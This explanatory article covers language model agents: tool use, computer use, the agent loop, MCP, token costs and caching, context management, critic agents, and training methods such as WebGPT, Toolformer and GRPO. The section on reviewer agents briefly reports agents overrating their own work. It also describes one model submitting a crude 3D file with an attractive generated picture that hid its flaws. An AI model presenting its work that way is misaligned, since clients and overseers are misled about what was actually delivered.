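# Language model agents with tools and internet access: what they can do, how they are tested, and what work they can take on

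## What changes when a language model can use tools and the internet?

A language model agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task by choosing each action and responding to its result. Agents can search the web, write and run programs, send email, fill in forms and operate office software. As of late 2026, they range from coding assistants for programmers to personal assistants that run errands for paying subscribers.

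The language model in an agent is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, based on the text so far. Learning to predict text well leaves a lot of factual knowledge in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this knowledge as a side-effect of training. The knowledge is patchy, so a model can state a famous date correctly and then invent an obscure one in the same tone.

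The model's other source of information is its context window, which holds the text, and sometimes images, that it can take into account at one step. This includes the user's question, the conversation so far and any document the user has pasted in. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and counts the reply in progress as part of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, released in September 2026, and Anthropic lists a million for Claude Fable 5.2. Either would hold several long novels.

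A model without tools has two limits. The first is that its training data end at a fixed date, which is 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Fable 5.2. Someone who asks either model in December about the autumn's news, without giving it anything to read, cannot rely on the answer. The second limit is on output. GPT-6 Astra, for example, accepts text and images but produces only text. *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, illustrates these limits with two requests. The first asks who the president is today. The model's weights may hold an outdated answer, which a single search would correct. The second asks the model to move all the research papers in a downloads folder to another folder and rename them by date. Without tools, the model can describe how to do this but cannot move or rename the files.

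A user can get around both limits by hand, pasting a news article into the chat or copying the model's commands into a terminal. Tools automate these steps. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a code interpreter or an email account. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and gives its inputs. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the call and puts the result into the context window, where the model can use it. The model still only produces text, but the harness now carries out some of what it writes.

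From here on, "agent" means a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and seeing their results until it stops or someone stops it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes this from a workflow, in which a programmer sets the steps in advance. A program that always searches once, summarises the results and emails the summary is a workflow, whereas an agent might judge the results poor and search again with different words. This freedom makes agents slower and more expensive to run, and early mistakes can compound, so Anthropic advises developers to use them only where nobody can predict which steps a task will need.

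### Four kinds of tool

Search lets a model find information newer than its training data. It also helps with facts too obscure for the model to have learned reliably, such as the opening hours of a particular clinic. However, the agent's answers then depend on the quality of the pages it finds, and long results use up the context window. Lambert notes that harnesses often have to shorten or summarise these results.

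Code execution lets a model compute exact answers. Lambert's example is printing π to 50 digits. A model that recites the digits from memory may get any of them wrong, since it generates each one as a likely continuation of what came before. If it writes a short program for a known formula, the interpreter returns the correct digits. If the model has misunderstood the question, however, the program will compute an exact answer to a different question. A system that produces only text can also deliver a spreadsheet, a chart or a formatted document by writing a program that creates the file.

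An agent can change records in other systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are sets of commands that one piece of software offers to other software. In Anthropic's example, a customer support agent can look up a customer's order history and then issue a refund or update the support ticket. A refund moves money, so a mistake still has effects after the conversation ends. Someone must first build the interface, connect it to the agent and grant access. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, reduces the work of connecting, because a developer can build one interface to a service and use it with models from different companies.

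Computer use lets an agent operate any program made for people, even one without a programming interface, by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the post that accompanied the first public version in 2024, describes the model working out how many pixels the cursor must move, horizontally and vertically, to reach a button. Anthropic warned that the model could miss a brief notification because it gets a series of stills instead of continuous video. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, lists what OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can operate this way: online forms, customer databases, calendars, spreadsheets, the business-reporting program Power BI, and the engineering programs KiCad and FreeCAD.

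These kinds overlap. An agent with a code interpreter and an internet connection can call an API from a program it has just written. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4 With Native Computer-Use Capabilities* describes a model that controls the mouse and keyboard by writing code.

### One request, with tools added one at a time

Suppose someone types: find me a dermatologist near home who accepts my insurance, and book the first appointment that fits my calendar.

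A text-only model can explain what dermatologists treat, list questions to ask the clinic and draft a polite email. Any clinics it names may have closed or moved since its training data was collected, or may never have existed. It can't check which appointments are available, so the user still has to find a clinic and book a visit.

With search, the model can replace the advice with a list of real clinics and their current addresses, and perhaps find a page saying which insurers each one accepts. It usually can't find open appointments this way, because they are behind a booking form that a search engine does not read.

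Code execution helps least with this errand. The agent can use it to sort thirty clinics by distance, remove those that don't meet the insurance requirement and save the rest as a spreadsheet, but this would be more useful with three hundred clinics.

With access to the user's calendar and email, the agent can take its first real actions. It can check which afternoons are free, write to two clinics, read their replies and enter the appointment once a clinic confirms it. If a clinic's booking system has an API and someone has connected the agent to it, the agent can book directly, but a small practice may well not have such a system.

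A browser lets the agent do most of what it still could not do. It can open the clinic's booking page, pick a time, type in the patient's details and submit the form, as the patient would. Passwords and payments used to interrupt this. Operator, the web agent OpenAI released in January 2025, stopped and asked the user to enter login details and solve the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer personal agents, called dots, can sign in to websites with saved passwords, and that Plus subscribers in the United States can now also have purchases completed inside ChatGPT, subject to their approval.

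The four tools don't cover the whole errand. If the clinic books only by telephone, the model would need another tool that places calls. It also has to notice if the insurer requires a referral first, or if the clinic's earliest free appointment is with a doctor who does only cosmetic work. No tool can supply this ability, which depends on how well the model interprets what the tools return.

### The argument for a general interface

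The booking example shows why developers put so much effort into computer use. A model that can operate software through the screen, as people do, doesn't need a separate API for each system. Much office work is already done on a screen, so such a model can attempt a very wide range of tasks without new engineering for each, and any improvement in this one skill helps with all of them.

Developers make versions of this argument in their announcements. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that developers had until then made tools to fit the model, and that the model could now fit the tools. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind Operator, calls screen, mouse and keyboard a universal interface and points to the "long tail" of uses for which nobody will ever build a special connection. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September 2026 that people "very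 painstakingly building these connections" had held up the field (reported by Franzen). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announcement for business customers says a firm can use the agent from the first day in the applications it already has, including those without an API.

All of these statements come from companies with a product to sell, and the claim that most needs evidence is that skill with one program carries over to others. Anthropic offered some evidence for this. It trained its first computer-use model on only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. OpenAI had more mixed results in 2025, when Operator struggled with screen layouts that had rarely appeared in its training and went through a lot of trial and error on them.

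The ability to operate a computer through its screen has not made specialized connections to applications obsolete. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the dots launch announcement, advertises connections to more than 4,000 applications through plugins, even though OpenAI promotes the underlying model for its computer use. This is probably because sending a direct command to a calendar is faster and less error-prone than finding the right place to click on a screenshot of one. The model can then use the screen for anything the connections don't cover.

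### Reaching a task and doing it well

The argument is about reach, meaning whether an agent has the tools to attempt a task. It gives little indication of competence, meaning whether the agent does the task well. When Anthropic assessed the risks of its new computer use feature in 2024, it similarly concluded that the feature mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, and does not add much to those skills. The programmer Simon Willison tested that release on a Sudoku puzzle on a web page. The model could operate the page but filled several squares with numbers that broke the rules.

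OpenAI published a small set of trials with Operator that shows the same gap on everyday errands. The agent used the same screen, mouse and keyboard throughout, so it was able to attempt every task. It succeeded in all ten attempts at entering a shopping list into a to-do application, but in only three of ten at searching a property site for a townhouse with a given price, size and energy-efficient design. When asked to find a concert hall in London for 150 people, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts if the prompt spelled out the hours and mentioned the site's filters, and in three of ten if it did not. OpenAI picked these tasks to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so the results don't indicate an average success rate. They do show that an agent's success can vary widely even when its tools stay the same, and that a few words in the request can matter as much as the task.

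Those results are nearly two years old, and agents have improved a lot since. On OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop software, Anthropic's first computer-use model scored 14.9% in October 2024 and OpenAI's scored 38.1% three months later. People scored 72.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes a task. This doesn't show that the model matches people, because OSWorld 2.0 is a different test, OpenAI ran only the part that works offline, and the scoring gives credit for partly finished tasks.

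Other tests in the same post leave more room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists under computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. The AutomationBench score is more than double the 18.1% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and higher than the 31.4% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had the tools to attempt the AutomationBench tasks but still fell well short of a full score.

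### From text browsers to general agents

The main steps took about five years. Lambert's history supplies the early ones.

- **2021:** OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model with a text-based web browser.
- **2022:** ReAct, which combined reasoning and tool use in a single stream of text.
- **2023:** Toolformer, a model that could call on a calculator, a calendar and search engines.
- **October 2024:** Anthropic's public test version of computer use. The Model Context Protocol followed the same year.
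- **January 2025:** Operator, first offered to OpenAI's Pro subscribers in the United States. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also dates from 2025.
- **March 2026:** GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with computer use built in.
- **3 September 2026:** GPT-6 Astra.
- **29 September 2026:** Dots, personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra around the clock, each with its own computer in the cloud.
- **2 December 2026:** Dots for ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what they might do unprompted, such as noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price and, once the user approves, starting a refund request. Their competitors include Meta's agent, Muse, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports.

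## How does an agent carry out a task?

Coding agents and personal assistants repeat the same short cycle. At each step, the harness sends the model a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with either a tool call or a final message. If it replies with a tool call, the harness adds the result to the record.

### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts a lot of text ahead of the user's request in the model's input: general instructions, a list of tools, the folders the agent may write to, and when it must ask permission. Each tool's entry gives its name, a short description and the inputs it takes. The shell tool, which runs commands on the user's computer, takes a command, a working folder and a time limit. Lambert points out that the model can use a tool only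 because the tool's description is in its context window.

The model then generates its reply. To read a file, it might call the shell tool with `{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "cat README.md"}}`. The call has no effect until the harness runs it. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes an old prompt that told Claude Opus 5.5 to reason in a scratchpad before acting. On three customer-support tickets, the model wrote the tool call inside its reasoning, so the call never ran.

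When a call arrives in the right place, the harness checks whether the agent has permission to make it, asks the user if necessary, and runs it. Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox that limits which files and network connections they can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other suppliers must provide their own safeguards.

The harness adds the result to the end of the record and sends the whole record to the model again. The model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so it reads its instructions, the request and all the earlier calls and results again before choosing each action.

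The cycle ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. This message may be an answer, a report on finished work or a question for the user. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls. Most harnesses also set limits that can end the cycle sooner. For example, the demonstration agent that Isabella He built for Anthropic's developers (*Context engineering*, 2026) stops after 12 rounds by default, or earlier if the record outgrows the context window. None of these stopping rules checks whether the task is complete.

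In an invented example, a user asks an agent how much the firm spent on couriers in October and wants the figure emailed to a colleague, Priya. The agent has three tools, for reading files, running Python programs and sending email.

| Step | What the model writes | What the harness adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_file("expenses/october.csv")` | Error: no such file. Available: 2026-09.csv, 2026-10.csv |
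| 2 | `read_file("expenses/2026-10.csv")` | 412 rows with date, supplier, category and amount |
| 3 | `run_python(...)`, a program that adds up the rows in the category "courier" | 1284.50 |
| 4 | `send_email("Priya", "October courier spending: £1,284.50")` | Sent |
| 5 | A message giving the user the total and confirming the email | Nothing, because the loop has ended |

The error in step 1 does not stop the run, because the model treats it as more text to take into account. The error message also lists the files that exist, which makes recovery easy. The file tool in Isabella He's agent does the same. If the message were only "error", the model would have to guess the file names.

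Recovering from errors gets harder as the record grows. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested agents on tasks averaging about 20 rounds of tool calls. They concluded that every model had major difficulty keeping track of tool errors.

Errors that produce no message are worse. If someone had filed two courier invoices under "postage", every call from step 2 onwards would still succeed, and Priya would get a believable total that was too low.

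### ReAct and the habit of reasoning between actions

Current agents usually write out reasoning between actions. This pattern goes back to ReAct, a method from researchers at Princeton and Google. Most earlier work had treated reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model wrote out its reasoning but could not look anything up, while other systems chose actions without writing out any reasoning.

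*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined reasoning and acting by counting a written thought as an action. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ and chooses from a set of actions *A*, such as searching or clicking. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. When the model chooses from *L*, it writes a "thought", which is added to the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought). A thought doesn't change the outside world or return a result, so it affects the task only through the model's later choices.

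The researchers used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without training it further. They put one to six worked examples in the prompt, each showing a person's thoughts, actions and the results. For comparison, they removed either the thoughts or the actions and results from the same examples. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | Reasoning only | Actions only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
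| HotpotQA: questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER: checking claims against Wikipedia | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld: household tasks in a text game, best of six prompts | not tested | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop: buying a product that fits a description | not tested | 30.1 | 40.0 |

Thoughts helped most in the game and the shop, where the agent had to remember what it had done and what was left to do. Without them, the model failed to break goals into parts or lost track of where things were. On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 of the attempts. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing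 useful. The best HotpotQA score, 35.1, came from a system that ran ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, took a majority vote among 21 attempts at reasoning from memory.

These scores are now far out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports 89.3% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, again with credit for partly finished tasks.

Researchers have also disputed why ReAct worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld in which the gains came from how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than from the interleaving or the content of the thoughts. Small changes, such as swapping in synonyms, also affected the results. This objection is especially serious for the ALFWorld result, because Yao and colleagues had written separate examples for each of the game's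 six types of task.

It matters less for current agents, which learn to use tools in training and don't depend on a few examples in the prompt. Training already helped in the 2022 experiments, where a version of PaLM with 8 billion parameters, trained on 3,000 successful ReAct attempts, beat every prompting method on the version with 62 billion.

### Three ways to operate other software

Suppose an agent has to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. It can send one command to the calendar's API with the meeting's identifier and the new time. If it uses the screen instead, it has to find the meeting, open it, click on the date, choose Thursday, save the change and check that it worked. Each step is a separate pass through the loop, with a new screenshot to read.

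The Model Context Protocol (MCP) usually works on top of an API, with a program called an MCP server wrapping the service. The application that runs the agent collects tool descriptions from each server and adds them to the model's list of tools. In Bolin's example, a weather forecast tool from an MCP server appears in the same list and format as Codex's own shell tool.

| | Direct API | MCP | Computer use |
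|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often one call per operation | About the same | Several steps per operation, each with a screenshot |
| Coverage | Services that a developer has connected to this agent | Services with an MCP server, which works with models from different companies | Almost any program a person can operate on a screen |
| Typical failures | Wrong inputs, missing permissions, no command for the operation | The same, plus faulty servers and too many tool descriptions | Misplaced clicks, missed notifications, unfamiliar layouts |

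An API usually rejects a badly formed date with an error message. But if an agent trying to move a Tuesday meeting clicks in the wrong place, it just gets another normal-looking screenshot, and the model has to detect that the meeting hasn't moved.

The July release notes of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says monthly downloads had quadrupled that year. Automated systems make some of these downloads, so the figures don't show how many users MCP has.

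The July version removed the opening exchange that set up a session between the application and the server. Each request now carries all the information needed to answer it, so a busy service can spread requests over many computers. A server can also respond to a call by asking for a missing detail or a confirmation. The application then repeats the call with the user's answer. Supabase, a database company, says this will let its tools check with the user before running a query that deletes data.

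Connecting an agent to tools still takes work, even with a common standard. Li and colleagues built their benchmark from 32 applications and 604 tools, most of them offered through MCP. They found that many open-source servers had bugs or lacked commands their tasks needed, so they repaired some and wrote others. They also gave each task fewer than ten servers, because irrelevant tools make it harder for a model to find the right one. According to Martin, Anthropic's platform now lets developers hold back the descriptions of rarely used tools until the model searches for them. MCP's maintainers report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation.

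### What a long run costs

Because the harness sends the whole record at every step, the model reads the early parts of it many times. Suppose the record starts at 5,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, counting both the model's output and the tool's result. The model reads 5,000 tokens at step 1, 7,000 at step 2 and 63,000 at step 30. The total for 30 steps is

30 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 150,000 + 870,000 = 1,020,000 tokens.

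Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens, so this reading costs $8.16.

For a run of *N* steps that starts with *S* tokens and adds *A* tokens at each step, the total is *NS* + *AN*(*N* − 1)/2. The second term grows with the square of *N*, so doubling the run to 60 steps raises the total to 3.84 million tokens and the cost to $30.72, almost four times as much.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. Before a model replies, it processes its input into an internal state, and caching saves that state. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads the saved state and processes only what is new. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Fable 5.2's prices as $10 per million tokens to process text and store it for five minutes, and $0.20 per million to read it back. In the 30-step run, the harness stores 63,000 tokens for $0.63 and reads back 957,000 for $0.19.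 The total is $0.82, a tenth of the original cost.

| Steps | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.02 million | $8.16 | $0.82 |
| 60 | 3.84 million | $30.72 | $1.97 |
| 120 | 14.88 million | $119.04 | $5.36 |

Bolin says that with caching, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation. The bill grows nearly linearly too. The cost of storing new text rises in proportion to the number of steps, while the cost of reading old text rises with the square of the number of steps, though at a fortieth of the normal price. In this example, the two costs become equal at about 100 steps.

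Prices vary between companies. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens for ordinary input, $12.50 for input written to the cache and $1 for input read from it. At those rates, the 30-step run would cost $10.20 without caching and $1.74 with it. OpenAI also doubles the input rates for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, a length this example would reach at step 135 if it continued.

These figures exclude the model's output, which costs $40 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. If the model writes 500 tokens per step, including its reasoning, output adds $0.60 over 30 steps. With caching, that is a large share of the bill, so the amount of reasoning has a big effect on the total. Martin reports that on 50 very hard programming tasks, the earlier Claude Fable 5 solved 11.5% at its lowest effort setting, for $5.35 per task, and 30.9% at its highest, for $19.00 per task. Some tools have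 their own charges, such as OpenAI's fee of one cent per web search.

Caching works only if the beginning of the record stays exactly the same. A clock time in the instructions can break it, and so can listing the tools in a different order, which was a bug in Codex's first support for MCP. When a setting changes during a conversation, Codex adds a new message at the end where it can and leaves the earlier text alone. The saved state can also expire during a long delay. If a tool took six minutes to respond just before step 30, the harness would have to store all 63,000 tokens again, and that step would cost $0.63 instead of about $0.03.

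Martin measured the savings from caching on tau2-bench retail, a simulated customer-service benchmark. About 93% of the prompt could come from the cache, which cut the cost by about 73% without changing the pass rate.

### Keeping a long task within the context window

Caching makes a long record cheaper, but the record still has to fit in the context window. At 2,000 tokens a step, an agent would fill a million-token window in about 500 steps. Reading documents fills it much faster. Isabella He's agent compares eight reviews of animals and other organisms used in research on ageing, and reading each review once takes about 329,000 tokens. Keeping the record short also helps before it reaches the limit, because models recall what is in the context less accurately as it gets longer. Developers call this context rot.

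The most general solution is compaction. When the record passes a certain length, by default 150,000 tokens on Anthropic's platform, a model summarises it and the agent continues from the summary. Claude Code also keeps the five files it opened most recently, according to The Daily Compress' *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's advice to developers. In early versions of Codex, users had to start compaction with a command, but now it is automatic. Codex's summary includes an encrypted item that preserves some of the model's internal understanding of the conversation. Any summary loses detail, and the agent may discover only much later that it needed something left out.

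If most of the record consists of tool results, the harness can replace old ones with short placeholders. The record still shows that the model read a document, and the model can read it again if necessary. This works better for files than for sources that may have changed, such as web pages.

An agent can keep information outside its context window by using a tool to write notes in files. It records findings, decisions or a to-do list and reads them back later, even in a new session. If Isabella He's agent learns on Monday that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, it can start from that fact on Tuesday, provided it judged the fact worth writing down.

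An agent can also keep only file names and links in its context, and search its past work and source material when a question comes up. Second Brain's *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* compares this to a programmer who knows where to look in the code without having memorised it. Programs can also save space in the context. In the courier example, the agent could have let its Python program open the expenses file directly, so that only the total entered the context and not the 412 rows.

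Sub-agents divide the work among several context windows. The main agent writes instructions for another agent, which starts with an empty record, runs its own loop and reports back. The Daily Compress reports that a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Ten sub-agents that each used 40,000 tokens and returned 1,500 would add 15,000 tokens to the main agent's record, compared with 400,000 if it did all the work itself. Shorter records also reduce rereading. Three separate runs of 10 steps, each starting from 5,000 tokens, read 420,000 input tokens in total, compared with 1.02 million for one run of 30 steps.

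Sub-agents can work at the same time, which suits research that branches in several directions. Agentic AI's *Context Engineering* cites a 90.2% improvement over a single agent for an early multi-agent research system at Anthropic. Anthropic now says that in its own testing, Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of sub-agents, and in some cases more than a thousand. But a sub-agent works from the information in its instructions, and if it misreads a source, the main agent may see only a confident summary.

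Most of these methods make caching less effective. Compaction and the deletion of old results both change the earlier part of the record, so the harness has to cache everything after the change again, which costs money. Removing a lot of text occasionally is therefore better than removing a little at every step. Anthropic's deletion feature has a setting for the minimum amount to clear, presumably for this reason. A sub-agent can share the main agent's cache only if its record begins with identical text and it uses the same model and effort setting. If the sub-agent takes too long, the main agent's cache may expire before the sub-agent finishes.

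### A second agent that reviews the work

In the basic loop, the model doing the work decides when it has finished. This is a weakness on jobs such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, where a poor result produces no error message. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, consists of such jobs, and human judges compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered.

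The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the benchmark's developers tested recent models using Claude Code and Codex, with an added computer-use tool, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. Each project had a time limit of 24 hours and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. The developers noticed that agents were too optimistic about their own work and rarely examined it critically, so they added a second agent to critique it.

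The first agent, the worker, produces a complete set of files. The second agent, the critic, opens them, takes screenshots and checks them strictly against the client's brief. The worker revises the files in response to the critic's objections and resubmits them until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The critic, rather than the worker, judges whether the job is done, and its objections give the worker something useful to spend the rest of the budget on.

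The Center says the loop improved results but doesn't give scores with and without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would be simpler to tell the worker to check its own work. In Martin's tests, however, an instruction to verify twice made Claude Opus 5 look up the customer's order a second time on every refund, which suggests that such instructions can waste money with recent models.

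A critic is limited by its ability to find faults. The Center also built an automated judge, an agent that opened the finished files and decided whether a client would accept them. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture made by an image generator. To discover that the picture didn't come from the model, a reviewer has to open and inspect the 3D file, which takes the skill with professional software that GPT-5.5 lacked.

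## How are models trained to use tools?

Training a model only to continue text doesn't teach it which commands a particular browser accepts. The model has to learn how to write a tool call, when to make one and what to do with the result. Two early projects that taught this were OpenAI's WebGPT, which learned from people, and Meta's Toolformer, which learned from its own predictions.

### WebGPT: learning from people

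*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected versions of GPT-3 to a text-only browser that used the Bing search engine. At each step, the model received a written summary of the current state, including the question and the visible part of the page. It then issued one command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The summary was its only record of earlier steps. When it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

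People used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, most of them from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and the model learned to predict their commands. Because a model that only copies people is unlikely to do much better than they do, the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person judged two of the model's answers to the same question. A second network, called a reward model, learned from these comparisons to predict which answers people would prefer.

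The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model ranked highest. Judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues gave more weight to the first comparison because the demonstrators had also cited sources and followed similar criteria.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly, but this helped less than choosing the best of 64 answers. In 58% of comparisons, judges preferred the resulting model to the one that only copied people, compared with 68% for the best-of-64 method. One likely reason is that the model can visit many more websites in 64 attempts, and the reward model can then compare what it found.

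### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

WebGPT's method needs people to demonstrate each new tool at length. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed only a handful of examples per tool. It trained GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and software ran them. A call stayed in the training data only if its result made the following text easier to predict.

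The measure is a weighted loss over the tokens *x*ᵢ, …, *x*ₙ that follow a call at position *i*, when the model also has some extra text *z* in front of it:

*L*ᵢ(*z*) = −Σⱼ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁), with *j* running from *i* to *n*.

The weights *w* add up to 1 and reach zero after five tokens, so a call has to help with the words immediately after it. A call *c* with result *r* stays if

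min[*L*ᵢ(no call), *L*ᵢ(*c* without *r*)] − *L*ᵢ(*c* with *r*) ≥ τ,

where τ is a margin that the researchers set for each tool. The minimum is there because the wording of a question can itself make the next words easier to predict, and only the benefit of the result should count.

In a web page that gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres, GPT-J inserted a question about the river's length just before the number, and the tool returned "6,853 km". This lowered the loss by 2.08, making the next few tokens about eight times as likely on average. In a medical text containing "85 patients (23%)", GPT-J inserted a call that divided 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, raised the loss by 0.02. If a call must lower the loss by at least 1 to be kept, only the first qualifies. The test is imperfect, because irrelevant results can also lower the loss. A search prompted by the phrase "fast train to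 success" returned an article about a rock single and still lowered the loss by 0.92.

After training on the text with the remaining calls, the model solved 40.4% of the problems in ASDiv, a set of math word problems, compared with 14.8% with its tools turned off. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, solved 14.0%. But GPT-J had generated each call independently, so the training data had no examples of using one tool's output as another's input. In the tests, the model could also make only one call per question. Lambert reports that Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, can make thousands of tool calls in a single attempt during training.

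### Learning from a stronger model

Today a stronger model often provides the demonstrations. Developers keep its successful attempts and train the new model to predict the reasoning and tool calls in them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, usually comes before reinforcement learning.

Copying works less well when the stronger model, the teacher, has much more stored knowledge than the student. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B to teach a version with 1.7 billion parameters. The student had less stored knowledge than its teacher but searched less often, and it made up answers. Ordinary demonstrations did little to fix this, because the teacher often answered partly from memory and the student learned to do the same without the knowledge it needed. Liu and colleagues then kept only demonstrations in which the teacher consistently looked things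 up. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts, the student's score rose from 53.2 to 70.6, close to the teacher's 73.1.

Filtering the demonstrations made almost no difference on BrowseComp-Plus, a much harder search test. The student scored 10.1 with ordinary demonstrations and 10.0 with filtered ones, while the teacher scored 21.0. A habit of searching does not seem to be enough for hard searches.

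### Reinforcement learning in tool environments

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. This has been the main way of improving agents since 2025. *CUA-Master* (2026) defines a training task as an instruction, an environment and a verifier, which checks whether the agent has achieved the goal. For example, the instruction might be to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. The environment would be a copy of a calendar program containing invented meetings, and the verifier would be a short program that checks the calendar afterwards.

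One round of training goes as follows:

1. The training system starts several sandboxes, each with an identical copy of the calendar.
2. The model attempts the task in each one, using the usual agent loop. Its attempts differ because it chooses tokens partly at random.
3. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights towards the better attempts and away from the worse ones.

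To decide which attempts count as better, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a variant of it. GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same task. If *G* attempts earn rewards *r*₁, …, *r*_G, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / standard deviation(*r*₁, …, *r*_G).

The table shows the results for four attempts at moving the meeting.

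| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, every token the model wrote in the successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, including those for pointless clicks, because the algorithm has no information about which choices led to the success. A lone success also has a stronger effect than each of two successes would. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

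In the last row, the formula would divide by zero, so implementations add a small number to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if every attempt fails. To avoid this, *TreeFlex* (2026) describes training only on programming tasks where some earlier attempts succeeded and others failed. For one of the agents it compares, only 217 of 500 tasks qualified.

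### Why training ignores the text that tools return

The record of an attempt contains both the model's own tokens and text from tools. In the courier example from the previous section, the model opened the October expenses file but did not write the 412 rows in it. Changing how likely the model is to produce those rows would not help it choose its next action, but the algorithm would do this if it adjusted every token in the record. After a successful attempt, it would train the model to recite the rows, and after a failed one, it would make the model less likely to produce them, even though they were accurate.

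In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) avoided training the model to predict search results. They marked each token with a 1 if the model wrote it and a 0 if the search engine returned it, then computed the loss only over the tokens marked 1. The model could still read the search results in its context.

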